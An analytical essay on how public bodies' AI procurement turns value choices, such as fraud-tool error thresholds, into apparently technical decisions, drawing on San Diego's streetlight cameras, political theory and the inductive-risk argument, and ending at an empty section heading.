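# How value choices about AI are relabelled as technical procurement decisions

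## How public bodies buy AI

Public procurement is how a public body specifies, buys, contracts for and renews goods and services. US cities generally buy artificial intelligence (AI) under the same rules as pencils and school buses, and most of the AI they use comes from private vendors. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee such purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves. The sample leaned towards large cities, so smaller ones probably depend on vendors even more.

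When a public body buys an AI system, the purchase can settle questions that few people would call commercial. A tool that flags benefit claims for investigation will flag some honest claimants and miss some dishonest ones. How many of each error to accept is a value choice, because informed people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about it if they weigh harms, aims or rights differently. But purchasing staff may see this choice only as a performance requirement or a software setting, and their job is to get a working product at a fair price.

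### What procurement rules are for

*Desiderata* (Schooner, 2002) lists nine aims that governments have for their contract law: competition, integrity, transparency, efficiency, customer satisfaction, best value, wealth distribution, risk avoidance and uniformity. It treats the first three as the pillars of the US system. Competition means that as many suppliers as possible can bid, which should bring the government better prices, quality and terms. Integrity rules out bribery and favouritism. Transparency requires the buyer to announce what it wants, to state beforehand how it will judge the offers, and to tell the losers who won and for how much. *Competition Principles Recommendation and Report* quotes a federal appeals court that gave similar reasons in 1940, saying that everyone should have an equal right to compete and that the government should be safe from favouritism, collusion and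 fraud.

Price matters throughout, but under a best-value approach the buyer may pay more for a better offer. Schooner concedes that most of the possible aims contradict one another, and quotes an older public administration textbook as saying that arguments about efficiency are often "really debates about what values government should implement". The rules also include social policy, but Schooner's examples concern the contractor (its size, whether it keeps a drug-free workplace, where its products come from) rather than how the product will affect the people an agency uses it on.

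### What is for sale

An imaginary city of 300,000 people pays a rent benefit to 20,000 households. Its six investigators can together check about 100 claims a month, and the city wants software to rank the claims so that they know which to open first.

Vendors would typically offer the city a predictive model, a program that estimates something unknown about a case from patterns in earlier cases. The earlier cases, called the training data, would be several years of claims, with each household's size, income and address history, and a record of how the claim turned out. The outcome that the model learns to predict is the target variable. No city has a record of exactly which claimants committed fraud, so the developer picks a stand-in, perhaps "an investigator found an overpayment". That stand-in also includes claimants' honest mistakes and the city's own arithmetic errors, and it exists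 only for claims that somebody chose to investigate. After training, the model gives each new claim a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, and the system flags every claim above a cut-off, the error threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed cases.

Simpler products are often called AI too. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), an inventory of state contracts prepared for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes programs that apply fixed eligibility rules much as a flowchart would.

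The city might instead buy access to a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains it on vast amounts of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as the developer prefers. The most capable of these models are known as frontier models. Customers seldom retrain a model and instead write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request, such as to summarise claim files and give no legal advice. The vendor keeps other controls. Its usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and the model may refuse a request because of that policy or its training. Vendors also sell these models as agents, which carry out a series of steps using other software. An agent could open a claim file, compare it with payroll records and draft a letter suspending payment, without anyone approving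 each step.

### From need to award

The imaginary city wants a predictive model for its ranking tool and follows the full procurement procedure. In *AI and Procurement*, Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) divide that procedure into defining a need, writing a request for proposals, soliciting bids, selecting a vendor, contracting and execution. They add that when agency staff cannot state a need clearly, vendors or consultants may frame it for them or persuade them that they have one. After reading an audit of overpayments and watching a vendor's demonstration at a conference, the city's head of benefits writes "reduce losses to fraud" in the budget request. A goal of paying every household the right amount would also have covered the households that the city underpays. No caseworker or claimant helps word the request, and nobody compares the cost of the software with the cost of two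 more investigators.

A project manager from the benefits department, an IT analyst and a procurement specialist then turn the line into a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the work and invites bids. They ask for a tool that connects to the city's case-management system, encrypts its data, ranks all open claims every night and catches at least 80% of the fraud cases in a test set. They set no limit on how many honest claimants it may flag. Johnson and colleagues found a similar emphasis in real reviews. IT staff commonly looked at security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. They did not typically ask whether the system measured what it was meant to measure, or whether it would work on data unlike its training data, because buyers of ordinary software assume the programmers have made it work.

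Staff who want to ask more can find the official advice hard to use. *Buying AI* (2024), by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to purchasing by English councils. It found 14 terms related to fairness and more than 50 related in some way to social benefit, some of them interchangeable and some poorly defined. It found no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

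The city publishes its RFP and gives vendors six weeks to respond, though many real purchases skip this stage. Publishing the RFP mainly helps bidders, who learn what the city wants and how it will score them. As Fergusson points out, large firms have an advantage because a good bid takes time and money to prepare. Residents can read the RFP if they know where to look, but the city doesn't have to reply to them. Even federal agencies, which must usually invite public comment on new rules, don't have to do so for contracts.

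Staff then score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three candidates for a live demonstration. The imaginary city gives up to 40 points for price, 30 for the functional requirements, 15 for security and 15 for the team and its plan. Vendor A gets 85 and Vendor B gets 81. Vendor B also offered to report every quarter how often the tool flags honest claimants, broken down by language and disability, but the scorecard has no line for that, so the offer earns no points.

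Whoever drew up the scorecard had decided the matter before the evaluators sat down, so the evaluators have made no mistake. According to *Your role as a procurement officer*, guidance from Open Contracting Partnership, a group that promotes better public contracting, procurement staff can have the most power over the evaluation model, while they advise the technology and project teams on criteria. An officer can also recommend user research with beneficiaries, but nobody in the imaginary city does.

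Cities differ in whether elected officials see the result. Some cities in the interviews required legislation to go before the city council for every contract, and others required it for none. The imaginary council approves the award in a batch with a paving contract and a photocopier lease.

Vendor B may now object through a procedure called a bid protest, but claimants generally may not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit body, hears federal protests. Under the regulations in its *Reference Materials*, only an "interested party" can protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award. GAO has no authority over state and local purchases, but local rules can be similar. In Utah, West Valley City's *Procurement Protests* opens the procedure to any aggrieved actual or prospective bidder, and guidance from NIGP, a professional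 body for public purchasers, uses GAO's test of direct economic interest.

A reasonable case for this arrangement comes from a 1970 appeals court decision, cited by Schooner, which treats the losing bidder as a watchdog for the public because nobody else is likely to complain when officials break the rules of the contest. But losing bidders mostly challenge what affects their own chances. Vendor B had a commercial reason to want the scorecard to include wrongful flags, though under a rule like West Valley City's it would normally have had to object before bidding closed. A claimant who wanted the same change could never have used the procedure.

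### From contract to renewal

Lawyers for the city and the vendor settle the terms, largely from templates each side already has. Fergusson describes a typical state AI contract as a bundle of the RFP, the vendor's bid, the signed offer and acceptance, and any later amendments. Together these set the price, the contract's length, who owns the data and who is liable if something goes wrong. One vendor manager told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating whether the vendor would cover the city against lawsuits for bias. Such a clause divides the cost of harm to other people between the city and the vendor. In another city, staff who could not reach their vendor discovered that the contract entitled them to five support calls.

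The cities also had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and three of the employees regretted terms they had negotiated before harms became known. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises buyers to run side-by-side trials and check references with other governments while they are still evaluating bids, which would let them learn some of this before signing.

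In the imaginary city, the first real trial is the acceptance test, in which the IT analyst checks that the delivered product meets the specification. The tool passes because it connects, encrypts, ranks the claims overnight and catches 83% of the fraud cases in a test set that the vendor supplied. Johnson and colleagues found that real vendors also reported figures from their own datasets, which made it difficult for buyers to compare products.

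During set-up, the vendor's engineer asks how many flags the investigators can handle. The analyst says 100 a month, and the engineer adjusts the threshold until the tool produces about that many. Staffing is a sensible consideration, but nobody asks how many honest households should be investigated for each fraud the city catches, and neither the council nor the head of benefits learns that a threshold exists. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends business rules that an agency's own staff can change without the vendor. That would let the city control such settings, but it doesn't settle which staff should change them.

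Eight months later the vendor retrains the model on claims from several cities, and the ranking shifts. The vendor decides this alone, without the people who scored the bids, and the city finds out from the release notes. Employees in the interviews had trouble switching off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities already relied on. Vendors often supplied no evaluation of how a system performed once it was in use, and one city's staff had to devise their own measures for a gunshot detector. Other employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

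After three years the contract comes up for renewal. Renewing it requires an amendment, and Fergusson notes that amendments can also add new AI services to an existing contract. The finance office asks about the price, and the IT department asks how often the system was down. By now the investigators plan their week around the list, and changing vendors would mean another purchase. A count of the flagged households that had done nothing wrong would be useful, but the contract didn't assign anyone to make one.

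### How much of this goes on

Figures for the whole market are unreliable. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, draws on EPIC's collection of more than 600 state contracts. It reports a median value of about $1 million and an average length of seven years. By its count, more than four in five of the contracts came through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates terms that other states can adopt.

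The contract table Fergusson published gives reason to doubt Kim and Kesari's median of $1 million. It has 621 entries with an estimated total of $720 million, or a mean of about $1.16 million. Most of the entries for the first few states are far smaller or have no total price. Of Alabama's ten entries, one is for $2.4 million, six are below $120,000 and three have only a unit price. Kim and Kesari may have used a later version of the table, which EPIC updates online, or left out the unpriced entries, but $1 million looks more like a mean raised by a few very large contracts.

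The number of contracts also needs care, because the table counts each state that could use an agreement rather than each negotiation. One Utah-led agreement for a chatbot appears again, at the same price, under Alaska, Arizona and California. This repetition also raises NASPO ValuePoint's apparent share. Arizona's list seems to include a single $121 million maintenance contract twice, under two versions of the system's name. The $720 million is a rough ceiling on spending. EPIC estimated prices for some shared agreements as if every participating state had bought everything on offer, and the announcement of EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) calls the sum a "total possible market reach".

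Kim and Kesari also did their own count, which bears more directly on what buyers negotiate. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from Utah, California and Florida. (They refer to "thousands" of contracts in their opening summary, which better fits the number of provisions.) Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions. Transparency terms such as audit rights made up 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability about 2.4%, or some 90 provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts. The count doesn't measure how strong each clause is, and one well-drafted audit right may be more useful than ten vague promises. But it does suggest that the imaginary city's contract, which doesn't mention wrongful flags, would not be unusual.

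### Which decisions were technical?

Some of the city's decisions were plainly technical. Competent people can test whether the tool encrypts its data properly or can rank 20,000 claims overnight, whatever they think about benefit fraud. Estimating how many honest households each possible threshold would flag is also specialist work. Other decisions are harder to classify: the choice among those thresholds, the use of overpayments as a stand-in for fraud, the requirement that covered missed cases but not false alarms, and the 40 points for price.

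A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that somebody needed the "technical acumen to say what is acceptable here" on accuracy, error rates and thresholds. Someone with that acumen can tell the city what the error rates are and whether the vendor has measured them honestly. But it may not equip them to say which rates are acceptable, and that decision may have looked technical only because it came up during a software purchase.

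## When a value choice has been relabelled as technical

The imaginary city's IT analyst made a value choice by telling the engineer that 100 flags a month would do. That alone is not wrong, because public bodies leave value choices to their staff every day and often should. Relabelling is a narrower failing with three conditions. First, the options differ in whom they harm or whose aims they serve. Second, someone settles the choice under a description that covers only cost, performance, security or compliance. Third, because of that description, a body that would otherwise have considered the choice does not.

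### Streetlights with cameras

San Diego's purchase of new streetlights comes close to meeting all three. In December 2016 the city's Environmental Services Department offered the council a way to cut energy costs, as Voice of San Diego, a local news site, later reported. General Electric would supply lights that the city could dim remotely, along with a $30 million loan that the city would repay over 13 years from the energy it saved. Some 3,200 of the lights would also carry cameras. Council members asked mostly about the interest rate and maintenance. One page in their packet listed "Surveillance" among the data services on offer, alongside parking and pedestrian planning, and nobody asked about it. According to La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*, the resolution gave the purpose as "retrofitting outdoor lighting citywide with energy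 efficiency technology" and left out the cameras. (La Prensa dates the vote it covered to 17 July, so the council may have voted more than once.)

Police began asking for footage in 2018, after a homicide. Government Technology's *San Diego City Council Approves Smart Streetlights Network* reports that they went on to use it in hundreds of cases, including 56 homicides or attempted homicides. In 2020 they also used it 35 times to look for evidence against demonstrators suspected of crimes during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Informed residents could easily disagree about whether the help with homicide cases justifies that much surveillance.

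Showing that the council would otherwise have considered the cameras is harder, because that claim is hypothetical. San Diego provides unusually good evidence because its council did consider them once residents objected. Cities Today reports that the mayor ordered the sensors off in September 2020 until the city had rules for them. The resulting ordinance requires community engagement, a privacy board review and a council vote for all surveillance technology. In 2023 the police asked for 500 cameras with licence-plate readers. San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) mentions nearly eight months of discussion. The privacy board advised against the plan, as did most of the dozens of people who spoke at the council meeting, but the council approved the cameras seven to two.

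Councilman Chris Cate remembered that the surveillance features came up at a staff briefing before the original vote, and that staff assured him police could not get the raw video. If he remembered correctly, bad information as well as a bland description kept him from pursuing the question, so relabelling does not fully explain the case.

### Descriptions that keep a choice off the agenda

A value choice can be relabelled as technical without anyone saying anything false. San Diego did expect the lights to save energy, and the staff who talked to Johnson and colleagues emphasised cost for an honourable reason, since they were spending residents' taxes. Johnson and colleagues also found that IT staff wrote their review criteria into requests for proposals as "technical" or "functional" requirements. An official who reads "functional requirement: catch 80% of fraud" has no particular reason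 to refer it to someone more senior.

The word "better" can also make a value choice look technical. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) criticises proposals to use AI to make better political or managerial decisions, because people disagree about what makes such decisions good and have to settle that before anyone can build the system. Council members can all support better fraud detection even if they would disagree about how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate.

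Sometimes a value choice escapes review simply because the purchase is cheap. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines early warning systems that vendors control, lists cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations as ways AI features arrive without triggering review. One city in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Many public bodies send only purchases above a certain value to senior officials or elected members. This makes sense for paving, where cost is a fair guide to importance, but cost is a poor guide to the importance of a chatbot that might advise a tenant facing eviction.

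### Cases that look similar

Suppose the imaginary council debates how many honest households it is prepared to investigate, then votes to let the head of benefits set the error threshold and report on it every year. The head of benefits may well pick the same number as the analyst, but this is open delegation because the council knew what it was handing over. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the underlying point about elections, where a voter can disagree with a result while having agreed to decide by majority vote.

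Relabelling differs from secrecy, which withholds facts. If the head of benefits had withheld the vendor's figures on wrongful flags, the council could not have discussed them, however alert it was. Relabelling can happen even when every document is public, as the San Diego packet was. It also differs from accidental omission. If a clerk accidentally dropped "wrongful investigations" from the agenda, everyone involved would still recognise the question and could take it up at the next meeting.

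Vendors also lobby. A sales director might tell the council in open session that catching fraud matters more than sparing a few hundred households an interview. The council may be too easily persuaded, but it is considering the right question. If the director had instead convinced a project manager to write that preference into the request for proposals as a performance target, the council might never have considered it.

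Some choices really are technical, such as when the analyst chooses between two databases that are equally secure and equally able to rank the claims overnight, and the choice makes no difference to any claimant.

Mountain View, California, had a policy that outside agencies could search its licence-plate data only with police approval. According to a City of Mountain View statement on its Flock Safety licence-plate readers (2026), the vendor, Flock Safety, turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's knowledge, and federal agencies searched data from one camera between August and November 2024. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reported that a statewide setting also stayed on until January 2026, some 17 months after the programme began. Although the case involves a software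 setting, on the city's account it was a breach of a value choice the city had already made, rather than relabelling. It would have been closer to relabelling if the city had had no policy and had accepted "nationwide search" as one more product feature.

### Whether intention matters

Environmental regulators have a longer record of relabelling value choices as technical than purchasing departments do. Wagner (1995) argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* that US agencies routinely presented policy choices as scientific findings, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not.

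In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its limit for ozone in the air. The science could support anything from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, considered both public health and White House worries about the economy, and chose 0.12. He later told an interviewer that it was "a value judgment". In its published explanation, the EPA spent fifteen pages on the science and four sentences on the economic effects. Wagner also describes officials who chose their answer first and then found studies to support it. In 1982 the EPA declined to regulate formaldehyde, citing inconclusive science. It changed course two years later under a new head, although the research published in between had, if anything, weakened the case for regulating.

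That is deliberate relabelling. In procurement, a head of benefits might call the threshold a "capacity setting" so that the council will leave it alone. Inadvertent relabelling is more like the analyst's answer to the engineer. Wagner also found a version of this at the EPA, where officials passed whole questions to agency scientists without noticing that part of each question was about policy. Some of the scientists kept researching a question that research could not answer, and others used their own values to answer the policy part.

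Relabelling can also be institutional, when an organisation's forms and incentives favour the technical description whatever anyone intends. Wagner attributes the whole pattern to such pressures. The EPA read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost when it set the ozone limit, so Costle would have given his opponents grounds to sue if he had published his full reasons. The imaginary city's scorecard had no line for wrongful flags, which put similar but milder pressure on its evaluators.

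The relabelling in San Diego looks mostly institutional and inadvertent. The programme's manager told La Prensa that the streetlight cameras did not capture video, and a city spokesman had to correct this. Councilman Scott Sherman blamed City Hall's habit of bringing big proposals to the council at the last minute, and the hearings on the streetlights lasted only a few minutes.

A value choice can be relabelled without anyone intending it, and the council still misses its chance to consider the choice. Intention affects how much blame anyone deserves and what is likely to help. An extra question on a procurement form may be enough for an analyst who relabelled the choice unintentionally, but an official who wants to avoid the council will answer it with another euphemism.

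### Three older ideas

Political scientists were debating how issues are kept off the agenda long before anyone bought AI. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, developed an argument from their 1962 article that researchers who study power only by watching decisions will overlook much of it. Dominant values, accepted rules and existing power relations can keep a grievance from ever becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They called this nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act, where someone has at least raised the question. In their example, taken from a study of a small town, school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values and its custom of unanimous votes. To the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen, they replied that a researcher can observe the latent issue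 and the bias that suppresses it.

For procurement, this is a good reason to read scorecards and agendas as well as votes. But the school administrators' grievances stayed unresolved, whereas a purchase resolves the matter, because the threshold has to be set at some number and the tool then starts flagging people. The administrators also knew what they were unhappy about, while a wrongly flagged tenant may not know there is a threshold. Bachrach and Baratz are also unclear about intention. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that they conflated covert control with a general bias in the system. Their text supports the objection, since they first write of "manipulating" values and procedures but later allow that leaders may sustain the bias unconsciously.

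The anthropologist James Ferguson's account relies less on deliberate manipulation. *The anti-politics machine* (1990) examines development projects in Lesotho that regularly failed to meet their goals, but still extended the power of the state bureaucracy and turned poverty and powerlessness into technical problems for experts to solve. This helps explain how well-meaning people can take the politics out of an issue as a side effect of their ordinary work. The account fits procurement less well because the bureaucracy in Lesotho gained power, while a city that buys a ranking tool may be giving power to a vendor whose engineers now in effect make benefits policy. Ferguson also describes an entire apparatus, whereas a city trying to fix its purchasing needs to know which line of which document to change.

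Of the three, Li's *The Will to Improve* (2007) comes nearest to describing what happens when an agency defines a need. Li, an anthropologist who worked in Indonesia, uses "rendering technical" for the way experts define a problem so that they can measure it and act on it. They tend to diagnose problems that their own remedies fit, much as the imaginary head of benefits decided that the trouble was fraud after watching a demonstration of fraud software. They usually leave out who controls land, work or money. As a consultant in the early 1990s, Li found that a scheme to get hill farmers in Sulawesi to plant cacao was helping richer people from the coast take the farmers' land. The justification was that the newcomers would use it more efficiently, so a choice about who got the land was treated as a technical question.

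Most purchasing staff, though, don't claim to know how other people should live, as Li's experts do. They claim only to know how to buy things. Li also insists that rendering a question technical is "a project, not a secure accomplishment", because the people affected may recognise the value choice in it. San Diego's residents eventually did, but they could see the cameras. It is harder for the flagged tenant, who only gets a letter.

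According to the book, when experts render a question technical, they also make it nonpolitical. *Practices of Assemblage and Community Forest Management*, an article Li published the same year (2007), lists "rendering technical" and "anti-politics" as separate practices, and the distinction is worth keeping for procurement. A statistician who works out how many honest households each threshold would flag has made the question more technical, but may also have given the council its first real chance to argue about it.

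### Two counties, one threshold

Alder County and Birch County have very similar caseloads and buy the same ranking tool, which the vendor ships with a threshold of 70. Alder's elected board hears from investigators, a tenants' group and a statistician. It argues for two evenings about how many honest households it will investigate for each fraud it catches, then settles on 70. In Birch, the installer asks whether to keep the recommended performance settings, and an analyst clicks yes. Birch's board would have wanted to discuss the question, but the only information in its report was that the product met its specification.

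The two tools treat the same kinds of household in the same way, so anyone who judges only by results has no reason to criticize Birch. Birch's defenders could add that the vendor has watched dozens of agencies use the tool, and that its default may be better than anything a part-time board would come up with. Deliberation also takes evenings the board could use for something else.

The problem in Birch is that nobody with the authority to make the choice made it. *Beyond Personhood* quotes a view that democratic decisions are legitimate, even when wrong, because the procedure behind them is likely to produce acceptable ones. Birch's threshold may be acceptable, but only by luck. If a wrongly flagged tenant asks why the county tolerates so many mistakes, Alder can give reasons, and the tenant can dispute them or vote against the people who gave them. Birch can only say that the threshold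 came with the software. If an update changes the default to 60, Alder's staff can check the new error rates against those the board agreed to accept, but Birch's staff have no agreed rates to use for comparison.

This is a fairly small wrong while the threshold is sensible and easy to change. The board could have avoided most of it by voting once to use the vendor's default and to be told about complaints. The wrong becomes more serious as the tool affects more people and the setting gets harder to change.

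San Diego's two rounds of streetlights are a rough real-life parallel, though the systems differed. The network the council debated in 2023 was much smaller than the first and came with a written policy against using it for immigration enforcement. The debate may have helped produce those limits, or the police may have offered them anyway after the first outcry. The debate gave opponents a hearing and a recorded vote, but they lost, and many of them had wanted more than that.

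If Birch's board had never taken any interest in error rates and would have approved the threshold however it was described, Birch would not have relabelled anything. This is awkward, because an indifferent board then looks better than a conscientious one. But the indifferent board's failing is neglect, which a franker description would not have cured. Technical wording is therefore never sufficient evidence of relabelling. One also has to know how the body handles similar questions when they are described plainly, or what it did once it found out what it had approved.

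### If every choice involves values

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined the values that machine-learning research promotes and concluded that even accuracy and efficiency are not politically neutral, because researchers have to decide how to measure them and how much weight to give them. If that is right, every setting in every product may involve a value choice, and "relabelling" could seem to be just a pejorative term for ordinary procurement.

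Even if every technical choice affects somebody, the term "relabelled" can still be useful. The choice between two databases may affect people through the electricity the databases use or the firms that profit from them. But no council would have debated that choice even with those effects spelled out, so calling it technical hasn't kept the council from a choice it would have considered. The same is true of most of what a city buys. Effects also differ in size, and a council is more likely to debate a threshold that sends 50 more honest households to an investigator than a few dollars of electricity.

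Some cases in between will be disputed, just as administrative lawyers dispute which official choices need published reasons. But elected bodies can sort a long list when they get one. 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies* reported that the San Diego council had 54 police surveillance policies to consider at a later meeting. After nearly six hours of public comment and discussion, the council passed 52 unanimously, including those for SWAT robots and vehicle trackers, and split over the streetlight cameras and the licence-plate readers.

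## Why setting an error threshold is a value judgement

A statistician can work out the effects of each possible error threshold, but philosophers of science have long argued that nobody can choose one from the evidence alone. Their argument, which was originally about scientists, is called the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### How sure is sure enough

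*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, even if the scientist makes it without noticing.

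Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion, that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have prejudices, were too weak. A defender of value-free science can answer that the choice of problem comes before the science and that good scientists keep their prejudices in check. It is harder to argue that deciding how much evidence is enough falls outside science. The same is true of the imaginary city's ranking tool. Even after the head of benefits has decided to look for fraud, and even if the developer is scrupulously fair, someone still has to decide how strong the signs of fraud must be before an investigator visits a household.

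Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found similar judgements much earlier in the scientific process. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the rats' liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who did the last count disagreed about how to classify some slides, so they voted. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while one who calls them all cancerous may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally help, but the pathologists could recognise the high-dose livers from other signs of poisoning.

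A fraud model learns from records that include borderline cases. An investigator who finds an undeclared week of work has to record it as fraud or as a mistake. If the agency tells investigators to record doubtful cases as fraud, the model will flag more cases as fraud. The model's scores therefore reflect part of the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases before anyone sets a threshold.

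### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that acting on a hypothesis requires a value judgement but denied that the scientist should make it. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it can't serve both well. It should instead report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

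Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and needs a standard of sufficient evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks don't print a degree of confirmation beside each law of physics.

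Jeffrey's division of labour suits a benefits office better than it suits physics. If a vendor says that certain claims each have a 12% chance of being fraudulent, the city can investigate a few hundred of them and see whether about 12% are fraudulent. The vendor would still decide when its estimates were good enough to release, but the city could check that decision and would choose the threshold itself.

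A product with a preset cut-off, such as Birch County's, doesn't work this way, because staff see a list of flagged households rather than probabilities. A score of 70 also may not mean a 70% chance of fraud, since many products' scores only rank cases. Real products also have default thresholds. The trade news site ID Tech reported that NeoFace, a facial recognition system made by the Japanese firm NEC, had a default matching threshold of 0.6, and that London's Metropolitan Police used this setting for live facial recognition. That number is a similarity score, not a 60% chance that two faces belong to the same person.

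Jeffrey's reasoning is a good argument against preset cut-offs. If one county follows up each flag with a phone call and another suspends the household's payments until the household proves its innocence, the second county should want much stronger evidence before flagging anyone. A vendor that ships both counties the same threshold is like the laboratory that has to use one standard of evidence to declare a batch of vaccine safe for both children and monkeys.

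A vendor that reports good probabilities still passes the value judgement on to the buyer. Douglas adds that people who use scientific results cannot weigh risks they never hear about, such as those arising from how pathologists classified the doubtful slides. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid such judgements in practice. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2020), a reply to a critic in the field of risk assessment, Hicks and two colleagues concede that the criticisms work against some versions of the argument but maintain that they do not answer the concerns behind it.

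### The ratio behind a threshold

With good probabilities, the choice of threshold comes down to a single comparison. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud (a false negative). If the agency flags the claim, it makes a mistake only if the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

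p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that allows for the costs of correct decisions, which the rule above treats as zero. These costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should flag every claim that is more likely than not to be fraudulent. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag every claim with a probability of fraud above 20%, although most claims just above that line will be honest.

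Suppose a state agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and can run its tool at a strict or a loose setting. (These figures are invented.)

| Setting | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,200 | 800 | 490 | 98.7% |
| Loose | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 94.9% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 98.0% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 600 more frauds and flags 4,410 more honest people, or 7.35 for each extra fraud. The loose setting is therefore better only if a missed fraud is more than 7.35 times as bad as a false alarm. About 12% of the 5,010 extra claims it flags are fraudulent, which matches the threshold that the formula gives for a ratio of 7.35.

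An accountant can calculate the ratio of what the two errors cost the agency, but has no special knowledge of how much weight to give the harm that an unfounded fraud investigation does to an honest household. If each extra fraud caught saves the agency $3,000 after the cost of the investigation, and investigating an honest household costs $400, then a missed fraud costs the agency 7.5 times as much as a false alarm, and the loose setting leaves it $36,000 better off than the strict one. Spread over the 4,410 extra honest households investigated, that is about $8 each, so the strict setting is better if an unfounded investigation does a household more than $8 worth of harm.

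Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think wrongly accusing someone is an injustice that no amount of recovered money can offset. They might prefer a firm limit on how many honest people the agency may flag. That position is coherent, and it is also a value judgement about the threshold.

### What "accuracy" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all claims that a tool classifies correctly. A bidder could truthfully advertise 98.7% for the strict setting, against 94.9% for the loose one, and an evaluator would naturally give the higher figure more points. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the evaluator has in effect decided that a missed fraud is no worse than a false alarm. Flagging nobody would be more accurate than using the loose setting. Few councils would agree to weigh the two errors equally if asked directly. Elkan points out that standard learning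 algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, so a developer can build in this equal weighting without ever discussing which error is worse.

A different performance requirement can lead to the opposite choice of setting. The imaginary city's request for proposals required a tool that catches at least 80% of fraud. The strict setting catches 60% and fails, while the loose setting catches 90% and passes. "At least 98% accurate" and "catches at least 80% of fraud" both sound like ordinary quality requirements, but each would rule out the setting that the other allows.

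Setting the threshold to match staffing can also hide the ratio, as it did when the city's analyst settled on 100 flags a month. Filling the list makes sense only if the hundredth claim is still suspicious enough to justify troubling the household. If it isn't, the investigators should check fewer claims. If hundreds of claims below the cut-off would also justify an investigation, the council may want to hire more investigators. The analyst couldn't tell which was the case without judging how bad each kind of error is.

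Informed people hold very different views on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. For tools that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the range for benefit fraud were similar, some reasonable people would choose a ratio above 7.35 and others would choose one below it.

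### A threshold that police raised and lowered

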